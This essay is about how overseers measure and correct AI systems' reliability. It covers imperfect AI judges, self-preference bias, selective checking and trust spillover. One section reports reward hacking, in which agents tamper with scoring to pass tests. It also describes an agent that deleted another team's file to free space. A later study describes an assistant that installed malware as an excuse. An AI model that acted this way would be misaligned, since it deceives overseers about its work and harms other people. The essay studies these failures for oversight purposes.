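In Gans's model, more knowledge doesn't make a system relatively more even. Doubling the number of pylons shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres, but 80% of the walk is still over the longer ones. Something similar holds for pooling. If a new version of C halved its error rate in every domain, the matching prior strength would rise from 10 to about 23. But both priors contain between one and two imagined failures, so two failed contracts would still be a serious warning. Gans also concludes that learning where a system is reliable takes a long time when tasks vary in many ways or when reliability changes sharply between similar tasks. His model is theoretical and places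 all tasks along a single line.

Morris, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) propose a measure of unevenness, or jaggedness, in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*. They calculate how many standard deviations a model scores above or below people on each task, cap extreme values, and use the standard deviation of the results as the jaggedness index. In their example, Gemini 2.5 Pro was 1.99 standard deviations above people with expert skills on a mathematics test and 1.02 below people on visual puzzles, for an index of 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro was above people on both, by 2.29 and 0.47, and its index fell to 0.91. Two tasks illustrate the method but are weak evidence of how even either model is overall.

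The index shouldn't set the prior strength directly, because it counts a model as smooth if its strengths and weaknesses match those of people. In the example, a model one standard deviation above people on both tests would have an index of zero, but it would solve about 65% of the mathematics problems and 87% of the puzzles. The index is better for showing where a system might surprise someone who expects it to be good at the same things as a person.

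### Where to draw the boundaries

Every pooling method starts from a given list of domains, and a different list can change the estimates. Suppose B's 20 contracts were 15 leases, all correct, and five merger agreements, three of them correct. B's record is 90% if contract review is one domain, but splitting it gives 100% on leases and 60% on mergers, the latter from only five checks. If both domains start from a prior mean of 90% with a strength of 10, the estimates are 96% for leases and 80% for mergers, a difference that matters to an overseer whose next contract is a merger agreement.

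The pattern could also be luck. If B were equally good at both types, both failures would fall among the five mergers about 5% of the time. An overseer who first saw the failures and then divided the contracts in ten unrelated ways, such as by length, language or client, would have about a 42% chance of finding at least one split this suspicious. Overseers can reduce this risk by choosing the boundaries before looking at the results, or by testing a suspected weak spot on new contracts.

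Narrow domains quickly require a lot of testing. Morris and colleagues warn that too few categories can hide strengths and weaknesses and that too many are unwieldy. They mention one list of professional skills with 232 work activities. An overseer would need 13,920 checks to test three systems on 20 tasks per activity. Pilditch generally recommends a separate group for each combination of factors that the tester varies and that might affect results, such as the model, the task and its difficulty. His tool then shares information among the tasks within each group.

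Subject matter can be a poor guide to whether results in one domain apply to another, even though it is the obvious way to divide work. *Beyond Scores* (2026) estimated models' fine-grained abilities separately on three benchmarks. The median correlation between two benchmarks' estimates of the same ability was 0.66, so two benchmarks could rank models differently on an ability with the same label. Weak correlations often came from abilities tested with fewer than ten questions.

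The form of the answer can matter more than the subject. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, models attempted the same text puzzles twice, once by choosing from a list and once by writing the answer. A Claude model scored 56% when choosing and 38.5% when writing, while GPT-5 went from 54% to 60.5%. An overseer who compared AI systems using multiple-choice questions about contract clauses could therefore pick the wrong one to write a contract review.

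## What should be checked, and what if the check is wrong?

Pooling lets an overseer learn more from existing checks, but each new check still takes someone's time. The overseer has to decide which outputs to check and how much to trust a checker who also makes mistakes.

### When a review pays for itself

Suppose a system completes a task correctly with probability p, a review costs c, and an error that nobody catches costs L. If the review catches a share d of errors, it saves (1 − p)dL on average, so it pays when

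(1 − p)dL > c.

If a review costs 2, an undetected error costs 50, and the reviewer catches every error, a review saves more than it costs when the chance of an error, 1 − p, is above 0.04. The overseer should therefore review the work of any system that is less than 96% reliable. System B is about 86% reliable on contracts, so each review of its work costs 2 and saves 6.8 on average.

The threshold depends heavily on the stakes. If an error costs 500, it rises to 99.6%. If an error costs 10, it falls to 80%, and the overseer could send out B's contracts unread. A worse reviewer also lowers the threshold, because there is less point in paying for the review: with one who catches 70% of errors, it drops to about 94%. (The formula leaves out the cost of fixing errors and of dealing with false alarms, which can matter if the reviewer is fussy.)

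Whether to use an AI system also depends on the cost of reviewing its work. Tomašev and colleagues point out that rigorous monitoring of high-stakes tasks can cost so much that it is cheaper to have a human do them. If checking a contract properly means reviewing it from scratch, the AI system saves nothing on the contracts that someone checks.

Uncertainty about p doesn't affect the decision for a single task, because the expected loss depends only on the mean of p. A system with an estimated reliability of 97% falls on the "don't review" side whether the estimate comes from a thousand results or from a guess. If there are many tasks to come, however, the overseer might want to find out whether the guess is right.

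Suppose there is an 80% chance that a system is 99% reliable and a 20% chance that it is only 89% reliable. Its mean reliability is 97%, and unreviewed work loses 1.5 per task on average. If an overseer reviews the first 20 tasks, each review takes 2 and saves 1.5 on average, for a net loss of 10. If two or more of the 20 are wrong, the system is probably the weaker kind and the overseer should keep reviewing; otherwise they can stop. This rule lowers the expected loss on each later task from 1.5 to about 1.06, so the first 20 reviews are worthwhile if at least 23 more tasks follow.

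A system can take a long time to pass the threshold. With a uniform prior, it needs 24 correct results in a row for its estimated accuracy to exceed 96%. A has five correct results and needs 19 more. B has made two mistakes and needs another 54 correct results without a failure. Once a system has passed and the reviews stop, the record won't show whether the next version is worse, which is a good reason to keep checking a few outputs at random.

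### Dividing a budget of checks

Suppose 70% of another system's tasks are translation, 20% are code and 10% are contracts, and the overseer can make 100 checks. The most precise estimate of the system's overall reliability comes from a split that the statistician Jerzy Neyman published in 1934. Each domain gets checks in proportion to its share of the work multiplied by the standard deviation of a single result, √(p(1 − p)), where p is the probability that a result in that domain is correct.

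| Domain | Task share | Reliability | Share × standard deviation | Checks | Cost of an error | Checks weighted by cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.153 | 54 | 5 | 19 |
| Code | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.080 | 28 | 10 | 20 |
| Contracts | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.049 | 17 | 50 | 61 |

Neyman's split gives translation fewer checks than its share of the work, because its results vary little, and gives contracts more. (Rounding leaves one check over.) The benefit is modest. The standard error of the overall estimate is 2.8 percentage points with Neyman's split, 3.0 if the checks follow the task mix, and 3.1 if each domain gets a third. An overseer who follows the task mix needs about 113 checks to match the precision of 100 checks under Neyman's split, so a rough split is fine for this purpose.

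The choice of what to estimate matters far more. If the overseer wants to estimate the expected loss from errors, they multiply each domain's weight by the loss an error there would cause, which raises the number of checks on contracts from 17 to 61.

Neyman's formula requires the reliabilities that the checks are supposed to estimate. Someone who plugged in A's observed five out of five on contracts would get a standard deviation of zero and assign no more checks to one of the cells with the least data. A pooled estimate avoids this, as does checking in two rounds and using the first to plan the second.

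The formula is also designed to measure errors rather than catch them. In the table, a perfect review of a contract prevents an average loss of 20, compared with 2 for code and 0.25 for translation. To prevent as much loss as possible, the overseer should review every contract before any code. Translation might then never be checked, and a sharp drop in its quality could go unnoticed. Spending most of the budget on catching errors and the rest on a small random sample from every domain seems a reasonable compromise.

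### Correcting for a checker that makes mistakes

Suppose an AI checker passes 95% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. A system that is 90% reliable will have a pass rate of 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.10 = 88.5%. A system that is 60% reliable will have a pass rate of 0.95 × 0.60 + 0.30 × 0.40 = 69%. The 30-point gap in reliability appears as a 19.5-point gap in pass rates, mostly because the pass rate overstates the weaker system's reliability.

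If the overseer knows the checker's error rates, they can undo this. Let r be the system's reliability, m its pass rate, a the share of right answers that the checker passes, and b the share of wrong ones. Then

m = ar + b(1 − r) = b + (a − b)r,

and solving for r gives

r = (m − b) / (a − b).

For the weaker system, the corrected estimate is (0.69 − 0.30)/0.65 = 0.60. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for AI judges. The denominator, a − b, is called Youden's J, and it is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to whether the answer is right. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the correction assumes the checker does better than random guessing.

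Dividing by J magnifies the noise in the pass rate. Even if the overseer knows a and b exactly, they need about 268 of these checks to estimate the 90% system's reliability as precisely as 100 perfect checks would. That is still much cheaper than 100 checks by a lawyer if each AI check costs a hundredth as much. On small samples, the correction can also give impossible answers, such as turning a pass rate of 97% into a reliability of 103%.

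The overseer has to estimate a and b from a calibration set, a batch of outputs for which someone has established the truth. Suppose the calibration set has 20 wrong answers and the checker passed six of them. That gives b = 30%, but the 95% Wilson interval runs from 15% to 52%. As b rises across that interval, the corrected estimate for the weaker system falls from 68% to 40%, while the estimate for the stronger one falls only from 92% to 85%. For strong systems, the checker's error rate on right answers matters more. If the checker really passes 90% of right answers rather than 95%, the stronger system's estimate rises from 90% to 97.5%.

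The error bars should therefore include the uncertainty about the checker. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of reviews of scientific papers, for example, used GPT-5.4 to judge which pairs of points from different reviewers were similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, GPT-5.4 correctly identified 61 of the 70 similar ones and 91 of the 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers then redrew both the papers and the two error rates at random 10,000 times, applied the correction each time, and took the middle 95% of the results as their interval. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) also gives an interval for the corrected estimate, and a way to shorten it by building the calibration set adaptively.

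A checker's reported failure rate can't be corrected for missed failures when the checker reports none. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an AI judge that monitored transaction agents in production and caught only about one kind of failure in five. If such a judge reported a 2% failure rate and never raised a false alarm, the true rate might be around 10%. But in one batch the actual judge reported 0%, and multiplying that by five still gives 0%. The paper concludes that someone with only that figure needs independent human data to put any limit on the true failure rate.

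### Error rates that depend on whose work it is

Measuring a checker's error rates once and using them for every system and domain can lead to serious errors, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows. Fiedler compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on questions with known answers, and had larger models judge their responses.

Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen in biology. The judge, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, so its verdicts on Gemma were nearly worthless. Its raw pass rates put Qwen ahead by 12.7 points. Correcting both models with one shared set of error rates put Qwen ahead by 33 points, with a confidence interval that firmly excluded the true difference. The correction increased the error because it divided a mismatch between the two models by a small J.

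The shared correction also failed in mathematics, though less dramatically. The models were within 0.3 points of each other, and the uncertainty intervals for J were consistent with the judge performing equally well on both. But the shared correction gave Qwen a lead of 8.9 points, about twice the lead in the raw scores. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each system and treating a large difference as a warning, though a small difference doesn't guarantee that sharing a correction is safe.

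The method that held up best in his tests was a version of prediction-powered inference. The overseer has an AI checker judge a large batch of one system's outputs, and has both the AI and a person judge a smaller random sample of the same system's work. The estimate is

human success rate on the sample + w × (AI pass rate on the batch − AI pass rate on the sample).

Suppose a lawyer finds 63 of 100 sampled contracts correct, while the AI checker passes 72 of them and 69% of the large batch. The sample was probably a little easier than the rest, so the estimate should be lower than 63%. For a checker with the error rates above and a true reliability near 60%, a w of about 0.73 gives the most precise estimate, which here is 61%. If the batch is large enough, this estimate is about as precise as one from 190 human checks alone.

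The AI's verdicts only adjust the human result, so a bad checker does limited damage. As J falls towards zero, so does the best w, and the estimate approaches the one from the human sample alone. In the biology test, the method correctly found that Gemma was better, but it put the lead at 14.9 points, about three times the true figure, and its interval didn't contain the true figure. The method also needs human labels for every system. At 50 labels per system in each domain, three systems in three domains would take 450 human checks, which many firms can't afford.

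### Learning a checker's error rates without knowing the truth

When nobody can say which answers were right, a reviewer can still estimate checkers' error rates from how they agree and disagree, as long as several checkers judge the same outputs. Dawid and Skene proposed this method in 1979 for clinicians who disagreed about patients.

The method starts with a guess about whether each output is right, such as the majority verdict. It treats those guesses as true and estimates how often each checker passes right outputs and how often it passes wrong ones. It then uses those rates and Bayes' rule to recalculate the probability that each output is right, and repeats the two steps until the estimates barely change.

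One accurate checker can outweigh two weaker ones. Suppose 80% of answers are right. Two checkers each pass 95% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, while a third passes 99% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. If the first two pass an answer and the third rejects it, the answer has only a 31% chance of being right, because the third checker almost never rejects a right answer.

Estimating a system's reliability and its checkers' error rates from the verdicts alone takes at least three checkers. Three checkers' verdicts form eight patterns, such as pass-pass-fail, and because the frequencies add up to one, they provide seven independent numbers. That matches the seven unknowns, which are the system's reliability and two error rates for each checker. Two checkers provide only three numbers for five unknowns. Even with three, a solution that swaps right and wrong answers fits the data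 equally well, so the overseer has to assume that the checkers are mostly better than chance.

The method also assumes that the checkers make mistakes independently once we know whether the answer is right, which is harder to defend. If the first two checkers pass an output independently, the chance that it is wrong is 2.4%. But if they are the same model under two names, the second verdict adds nothing and the chance is 7.3%. The method would count their constant agreement as evidence that both are accurate. Without knowing which outputs are right, we can't detect this mistake from three checkers' verdicts. Having a person check a few outputs thoroughly would help a lot.

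### AI judges favour work that resembles their own

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI judges share mistakes with the systems they judge. Accurate models agree often even if their mistakes are independent, so counting how often they agree isn't enough. Two independent models with 90% accuracy will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. One existing measure therefore calculates how much of the remaining 18% the models also agree on. Goel and colleagues refined it to account for which wrong answer each model gives and the probability it assigns to each option.

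Researchers had nine AI judges mark 39 models' written answers to hard questions without an answer key, and measured the models' accuracy using multiple-choice versions of the questions. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself. The relationship was weaker but still significant after the researchers controlled for accuracy, with partial correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. In one case, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, compared with 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the smaller Qwen model scored 41% on the multiple-choice version and the Llama model scored 51%.

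A judge that favours a strong model can look biased when the model's work is simply good. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) accounted for this by comparing how much support the same model got from a judge in its own family and from judges in other families. No judge saw its own answers. In 9,312 comparisons across four families, the same-family advantage ranged from 3.4 percentage points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma. The average, 6.7 points, is larger than eight of the nine gaps between adjacent models in the top ten of a public leaderboard.

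The same study also found that swapping the order of the two answers led the judges to name a different winner in 55% of cases. An overseer who uses an AI judge to compare two systems should therefore run every comparison in both orders.

Familiar wording seems to explain part of the family advantage. Judges found text from their own family more predictable, and accounting for this reduced the estimated effect by 61%. This may help explain two results that seem to conflict. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every judge in a medical test ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges did, and that hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), self-preference disappeared when ten models judged anonymous work, but that work consisted of sets of story constraints picked from a shared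 pool, which carry no writing style. When the researchers added labels, judges raised the scores of work labelled as their own and lowered the scores of work labelled as another's, whoever had produced it. Hiding names is therefore worthwhile, but it can't remove a preference that comes from the text.

The bias also varies by domain. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) found self-preference in five of six judges; the exception, Claude Haiku 4.5, had a bias near zero across a mix of domains. But an earlier study cited in the paper found that the same model strongly favoured its own programming answers and marked down its own medical ones. An average near zero therefore doesn't show that a judge is fair in any particular domain.

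The models in the first two studies date from 2024, and these effects may well differ in size for current models. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes were becoming more similar as the models improved, which would make it harder to find an independent judge. A sensible precaution is to choose a judge from a different developer than any of the candidates and to have a person recheck some of its passes for each system. If the judge shares a system's mistakes, b will be higher for that system, and measuring the increase requires labels for that system's work.

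### Results that are missing, selected or late

In the examples so far, the overseer checks a random sample. In practice, people check what looks suspicious, and they learn nothing new about a system that gets no work. If B gets all the difficult contracts because it is the best, the harder work will make its record look worse.

Selective checking can badly distort a system's record, but the overseer can correct the record if they know how the selection worked. Suppose that 200 of a system's 1,000 outputs look odd, and that half of the odd ones and 95% of the rest are right. The true reliability is 86%. The overseer checks half of the odd outputs and a tenth of the others, and finds that 50 of the 100 odd ones and 76 of the 80 ordinary ones are right. The raw record is 126 out of 180, or 70%. Counting each checked odd output twice and each checked ordinary one ten times gives 100 + 760 =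 860 out of 1,000, which matches the true 86%. This correction only works if the ordinary outputs had some chance of being checked, so an overseer who checked only the odd ones could not recover the true figure.

Some errors, such as a missed clause in a contract, surface only after months. Suppose clients have reported four errors in 100 contracts after six months, and in the past about 40% of errors surfaced within that time. The likely total is then ten.

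Silence from a client is a weak check. It passes every right answer and, in this example, 60% of wrong ones, so the correction for a faulty checker puts the share of right answers at (0.96 − 0.60)/0.40 = 90%. An overseer who ignores the delay in reporting errors will tend to favour newer systems. If only 10% of errors surface in the first month, an equally unreliable system that started a month ago would have one reported error in 100 contracts and appear four times as reliable. By the time the other nine surface, the developer may have replaced the version that made them.

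### How correction hides a system's weaknesses

When people fix errors before work goes out, the finished work looks better than the system that produced it. *Minimal Oversight* (Azevedo, 2026) calls this masking. If a system gets a share p of its work right, and a reviewer sees everything and catches a share d of the errors, the share of finished work that is right is p + (1 − p)d. With a reviewer who catches 70% of errors, B's contracts go from 86% right to 96%, and a less reliable system's go from 40% to 82%. The gap between the two systems shrinks from 46 points to 14.

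Masking also hides decline. If B's reliability dropped by ten points, the finished work would get worse by only three, and a firm that tracked client complaints might not notice. The reviewers would be fixing far more mistakes, but they would notice the decline only if someone recorded the fixes. Azevedo recommends logging whether each output was right both before and after correction. Even the log of fixes overstates the system's reliability because it leaves out the errors the reviewer missed. At B's level of reliability, a reviewer who catches 70% of errors will correct about 9.5% of contracts, so B will seem to be right 90.5% of the time.

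Azevedo also gives a formula for the share of work someone has to review to reach a quality target: (target − p)/((1 − p)d). For 95% of B's contracts to be correct, this reviewer would have to review about 90% of them. Even reviewing all of them would not reach 97%, so the firm would need a better system or a better reviewer to meet that target.

Azevedo's rule for allocating work is less convincing. He assumes that the cost of oversight rises with the square of the amount of work delegated, and that it is higher where reliability is close to 0 or 1. Minimising this cost while getting enough correct work done gives each domain a share proportional to p√(p(1 − p)), where p is its reliability, up to a cap. The share is largest at a reliability of 75%. For the three domains in the table above, the rule allocates 25% of the work to translation, 39% to code and 36% to contracts.

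Below the cap, the formula delegates less than a third as much work in a domain where the system is 99% reliable as in one where it is 75% reliable. With a review cost of 2 and an error cost of 50, an overseer should instead delegate more in the 99% domain, without review. The reasoning behind the formula's peak is that review rarely finds errors in very reliable work and that very unreliable work needs too much redoing. That would be a fair argument about where to put reviewers, but not about how much work to delegate. The formula also omits the cost of an error, which changed the number of checks on contracts from 17 to 61 in the table.

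Azevedo acknowledges that his theory assumes results are either right or wrong, the reviewer's catch rate is fixed, different stages of a workflow fail independently, and systems don't adapt to the reviewer. He tested it on simulations built from the same assumptions and on a reconstructed software workflow, but didn't compare it with strong alternatives. In the simulations, prioritizing uncertain items and sending them to the right reviewer raised quality from 54.5% to 57.9%. These limits don't weaken the point about masking, which follows from simple arithmetic, but there is no evidence yet that the allocation rule would help a real firm.

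### Passing the check without doing the task

A program that tests code costs little to run, is consistent and isn't biased towards a particular style. But an AI agent can sometimes pass the test without doing the work, for example by tampering with the scoring. Researchers call this reward hacking, or cheating.

The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates of 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7, and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was using. A check on disk space alone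 would have passed this run because the agent did free the space.

The same test can have very different error rates for different systems. Suppose two systems each pass 80 of 100 coding tests, but one cheated on two of its passes and the other on 30. They actually solved 78 and 50. The test passed 9% of the first system's wrong answers (two of 22) and 60% of the second's (30 of 50), so no single correction would be right for both.

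The tracker's rates can't supply that correction directly, because they count the runs in which an agent cheated, not the passes it gained by cheating. They also come from a small set of scenarios. Faisal reports an interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, whose estimate is also 4.1%, so small differences near the top of the ranking may be luck, but the gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is not. A low rate also doesn't show that a system is safe in other ways. Google's newest models were among the strongest at resisting prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads.

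Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, measured how cheating affects scores by giving 22 models a set of cybersecurity tasks and having each of the 1,518 runs audited. Under ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. For some models, the pass rate was as much as five times too high. Prompts with explicit prohibitions and penalties cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four of the models cheated more when given a prompt of this kind.

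The checks used to measure cheating can also miss cases. The UK AI Security Institute uses an AI monitor to look for cheating in records of agents' actions, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats the resulting rates as lower bounds. NIST had people confirm every case of successful cheating that its tool found in old test records, which removes false alarms but doesn't find the cases the tool missed. An overseer who investigates only failures will never find a pass obtained by cheating, so some of the random checks should cover work that has already passed.

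## Does one system's failure lower people's trust in the others?

When a check shows that a system missed a clause or cheated on a test, the result belongs in that system's column of the table, but people often trust other systems less too. Researchers have studied this spillover since the early 1990s, mostly with industrial controls, cockpit gauges and drones, and more recently with AI.

Researchers distinguish between two trust strategies. Someone with component-specific trust judges each system by its own performance, while someone with system-wide trust lets one system's failures affect their trust in the others. At the extreme, they treat all the systems as one (complete pooling). But researchers also use "system-wide trust" for much weaker effects. *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez, Watkins and Pak, 2022) applies the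 term to any influence of one component on trust in another, so a person can know which system is worse and still count as having system-wide trust.

### Two, four and eight gauges

The earliest evidence suggested that people trust each component separately. In the 1990s, Lee and Moray had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant with three subsystems, which they could control by hand or leave to automation. When one subsystem occasionally failed, trust in it could fall without affecting trust in the other two.

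Participants in Keller and Rice's (2009) *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* seemed to combine their experience of two automated aids into one estimate for the whole system, although the aids differed in reliability. The 36 participants followed a moving target on a screen, as if flying a drone, while watching two gauges for faults. Each gauge had its own aid, whose diagnosis they could accept or ignore. The aids were right 100%, 85% or 75% of the time, according to *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (Rice, Winter and colleagues, 2016).

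In an experiment with two gauges, one unreliable aid is half the system, so later experiments used more gauges. *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (Geels, Rice and colleagues, 2011) used four, with aids that were either 70% or 100% reliable. *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice, 2013) used eight, with one aid that was 70% reliable and seven that were 100% reliable. Both experiments found spillover.

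In the eight-gauge experiment, the bad aid's false alarms lowered trust in the perfect aids more than its missed faults did. The false alarms made participants less willing to act on the perfect aids' alarms and less willing to rely on those aids when they were silent. If the same holds for AI reviewers, one that keeps flagging good contracts could lower a team's trust in its other reviewers more than one that misses bad clauses, even though a missed clause usually does more harm.

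Under complete pooling, a person judges every aid by the group's average accuracy. If one aid is 70% accurate and three are 100% accurate, the average is 92.5%, so the person would trust the perfect aids too little and the bad one far too much. With seven perfect aids instead of three, the average rises to 96.25%. In the earlier cost example, an overseer could skip reviews at 96% accuracy, so an overseer who went by the average would skip them for all eight aids, including the one that is wrong 30% of the time.

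Giving people more information doesn't always stop one system's failure from lowering their trust in the others. Geels and colleagues found that information about the aids and feedback on their results improved overall performance, but participants still largely treated the aids as one system when deciding whether to agree with them. Winter, Rice and Reid, in *Using System-wide Trust Theory to Analyze Passenger Loss of Trust*, describe a four-gauge experiment in which people received accurate, detailed figures on each aid's reliability and still lost trust in the reliable ones. Lopez and colleagues review two attempts to prevent this spillover with simulated drones. When Walliser, de Visser and Shaw gave people feedback on every component, people trusted the components to different degrees but still lowered their trust in the reliable ones. Kluck and colleagues gave four drones different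 colours, sizes and wing shapes, but the spillover persisted. An overseer who shows a team the table of track records therefore shouldn't assume that the team will judge each system separately.

Spillover also appears when people only imagine a failure. Winter and colleagues asked 98 Europeans to picture a flight, and told some of them that the oxygen masks dropped by mistake. Those participants trusted the autopilot, flaps, landing gear and video screen less than the control group did, and in most cases the drop was nearly as large as for the masks. Rice and colleagues also found spillover in two experiments. In one, 94 Americans imagined the same flight. In the other, 120 imagined driving a rental car, and only some were told that its fuel warning was faulty. The only personal characteristic that predicted the size of the spillover was how negatively people felt about automation failures;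 age, income and knowledge of automated devices did not predict it.

Winter and colleagues call the passengers' inference somewhat illogical, which seems too harsh. A passenger who knows nothing about the flaps could reasonably take the masks as a sign that the airline maintains its aircraft badly. Participants in the gauge experiments had less reason to make such an inference, because they could see the perfect aids get everything right.

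### Fighter pilots and four drones

Most of the gauge experiments used university students. Lyons and colleagues tested 13 experienced US fighter pilots, active and retired, and published the experiment in the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*. Dolan (2024) reports on it in *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*. Each pilot monitored four uncrewed aircraft through six scenarios in a realistic cockpit simulator. In four of the scenarios, one aircraft made an error.

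In Mator and Piper's *The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems*, the faulty aircraft lagged behind its formation and then corrected itself. If the pilot didn't report this within 20 seconds, an air battle manager pointed it out over the headset. After each scenario, the pilot picked one aircraft to strike a valuable ground target and rated each aircraft for trust and for the mental effort it demanded.

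The faulty aircraft required more effort from the pilots but didn't significantly lower their trust in the other three. Giving the aircraft two platform names and suggesting that their capabilities differed had no clear effect.

Thirteen people are too few to rule out a moderate effect. A simple paired comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in trust only if the average drop were at least about 0.84 times its standard deviation across people. It would miss a drop of half a standard deviation about six times in ten. Lyons also stresses that the sample was small and the study needs replication.

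Expertise is a plausible explanation for the result, but the experiment can't test this because no novices flew the same scenarios. The error was also mild, and every pilot knew from the headset message which aircraft had made it. An overseer often can't tell that quickly which of several AI systems introduced a mistake into a document.

### One voice or four

Lopez and colleagues tested whether people more easily treat systems as separate when each has its own voice. They had 82 students set the lights in four rooms of a simulated smart home, either by hand or through a voice assistant. Half had one assistant for the whole house, and the others had an assistant with a different name and voice in each room. Voice control worked every time in the first 12 trials. In the next 48, it worked only 60% of the time in the living room but still worked every time in the other rooms.

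The table gives average trust on a scale from 0 to 100 after each block of trials.

| Room | One voice: after block 1 | One voice: after block 2 | Four voices: after block 1 | Four voices: after block 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living room (falls to 60%) | 47 | 21 | 45 | 24 |
| Bedroom | 45 | 68 | 46 | 42 |
| Kitchen | 46 | 65 | 45 | 43 |
| Dining room | 46 | 63 | 44 | 41 |

When each room had its own voice, only trust in the living room changed significantly. When all the rooms shared one voice, trust changed in every room, which Lopez and colleagues interpret as system-wide trust. But trust in the three perfect rooms went up, the opposite of what happened with the gauges, perhaps because those rooms looked better next to a bad one.

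Participants may also have been learning that the other rooms worked. They gave the assistants only about a third of the tasks, and an assistant reported results only on tasks it had received, so a typical participant had heard of roughly four successes per room by the first trust rating. Participants heard of many more in the second block, but learning doesn't explain why those with four voices didn't gain trust too. A control group whose living room kept working would have helped to settle this.

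Either way, people who heard one voice ended up with a more accurate view of the good rooms. Separate voices may have prevented spillover, but they left people with too little trust in three assistants that never failed.

The effect on behaviour is less clear. With one voice, use of the automation in the perfect rooms rose from about 34% of trials to 51%, while with four voices it stayed near 35%. However, there was no statistically reliable difference between the two groups in how use changed from room to room. Both groups used the living-room assistant less after it began to fail.

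Several factors could explain why spillover varies so much between experiments. Lopez and colleagues point out that many experiments that found spillover had time pressure, a hard main task or a second task, whereas their own participants could easily set the lights by hand. Experience may also matter, since only three of the earlier studies ran over several days, and all three are among the few that found component-specific trust. The pilots had a demanding task and little time with each aircraft, so years of flying are a likelier explanation for their results than an easy workload.

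### From one AI to all of them

People may read in the news about the failure of an AI system they have never used, and then have to decide what to expect from another one. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 experiments on such cases, with 3,724 participants.

In one experiment, people read that either an algorithm or a person in Arkansas had wrongly cut a disabled woman's care hours. They then rated how likely another algorithm or person in Kentucky was to make wrong calculations. The average rating was 5.32 out of 7 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person. People with a background in technology showed a similar gap in a related experiment, and in another, scores on a test of AI knowledge made no difference. People who read about a faulty algorithm also said they were less willing to apply for benefits that another algorithm would calculate.

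Longoni and colleagues argue that people see algorithms as more alike than they see other people. To test this, they told some participants that states used different contractors and that the resulting algorithms had very little in common. The average rating for the second algorithm fell from 5.28 to 4.64, close to the 4.45 for a person. The gap between the algorithm and the person also disappeared when a person would make the final decision with the algorithm's help.

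This is encouraging for an overseer, because a belief about similarity is easier to correct than a general dislike of algorithms. But the message came close to telling participants not to generalise, and a brief note that two systems come from different developers may have a weaker effect. The experiments show that people expect more errors from a second algorithm than from a second person, but they cannot show how much the first failure lowered trust, because no group read about an algorithm working properly.

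There are other explanations for the gap. *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* (2026) also found in four experiments that people generalise AI errors more broadly than comparable human errors, and attributes this to a belief that AI is inflexible and can't learn from its mistakes. *One Bad Apple* (Richardson, Sachin and Schecter, 2024) proposes that a bad experience with one algorithm lowers people's confidence in what humans and AI can achieve together, which could turn them against unrelated algorithms.

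Deliberate wrongdoing by one assistant can also make people expect worse of others, though the effect isn't always larger for AI than for humans. In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025) had people read about an assistant that installed malicious software at work to have an excuse for falling behind. In a study with 720 participants, the story raised people's expectation that chatbot assistants in general would act immorally from 2.74 to 3.93 on a seven-point scale. When the assistant in the story was human, the same expectation about human assistants rose from 2.67 to 3.49. The difference between the two increases wasn't statistically significant.

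A second study, with 684 participants, named the assistant Ezal and asked about all AIs and all humans. The spillover persisted for AIs and disappeared for humans. Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard, but part of it could be sound reasoning. Everyone has met thousands of people, so one bad human assistant is almost no evidence about humanity. The participants had much less experience with AI, and a belief based on little evidence should change more. Both studies measured moral judgement, and people who think worse of AI in general may still use it.

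One system's success can also raise people's trust in others. Okuoka, Enami and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-device trust transfer*, showed 600 people a video of a self-driving car parking successfully. Afterwards, they had more trust in a different vehicle, or in a delivery drone, that they hadn't yet seen at work. Giving each device its own animated character reduced the gain in general trust, which fits the smart-home result. For an overseer, this spillover may be more dangerous than a loss of trust, since it can lead a team to stop checking a system that has no record of its own.

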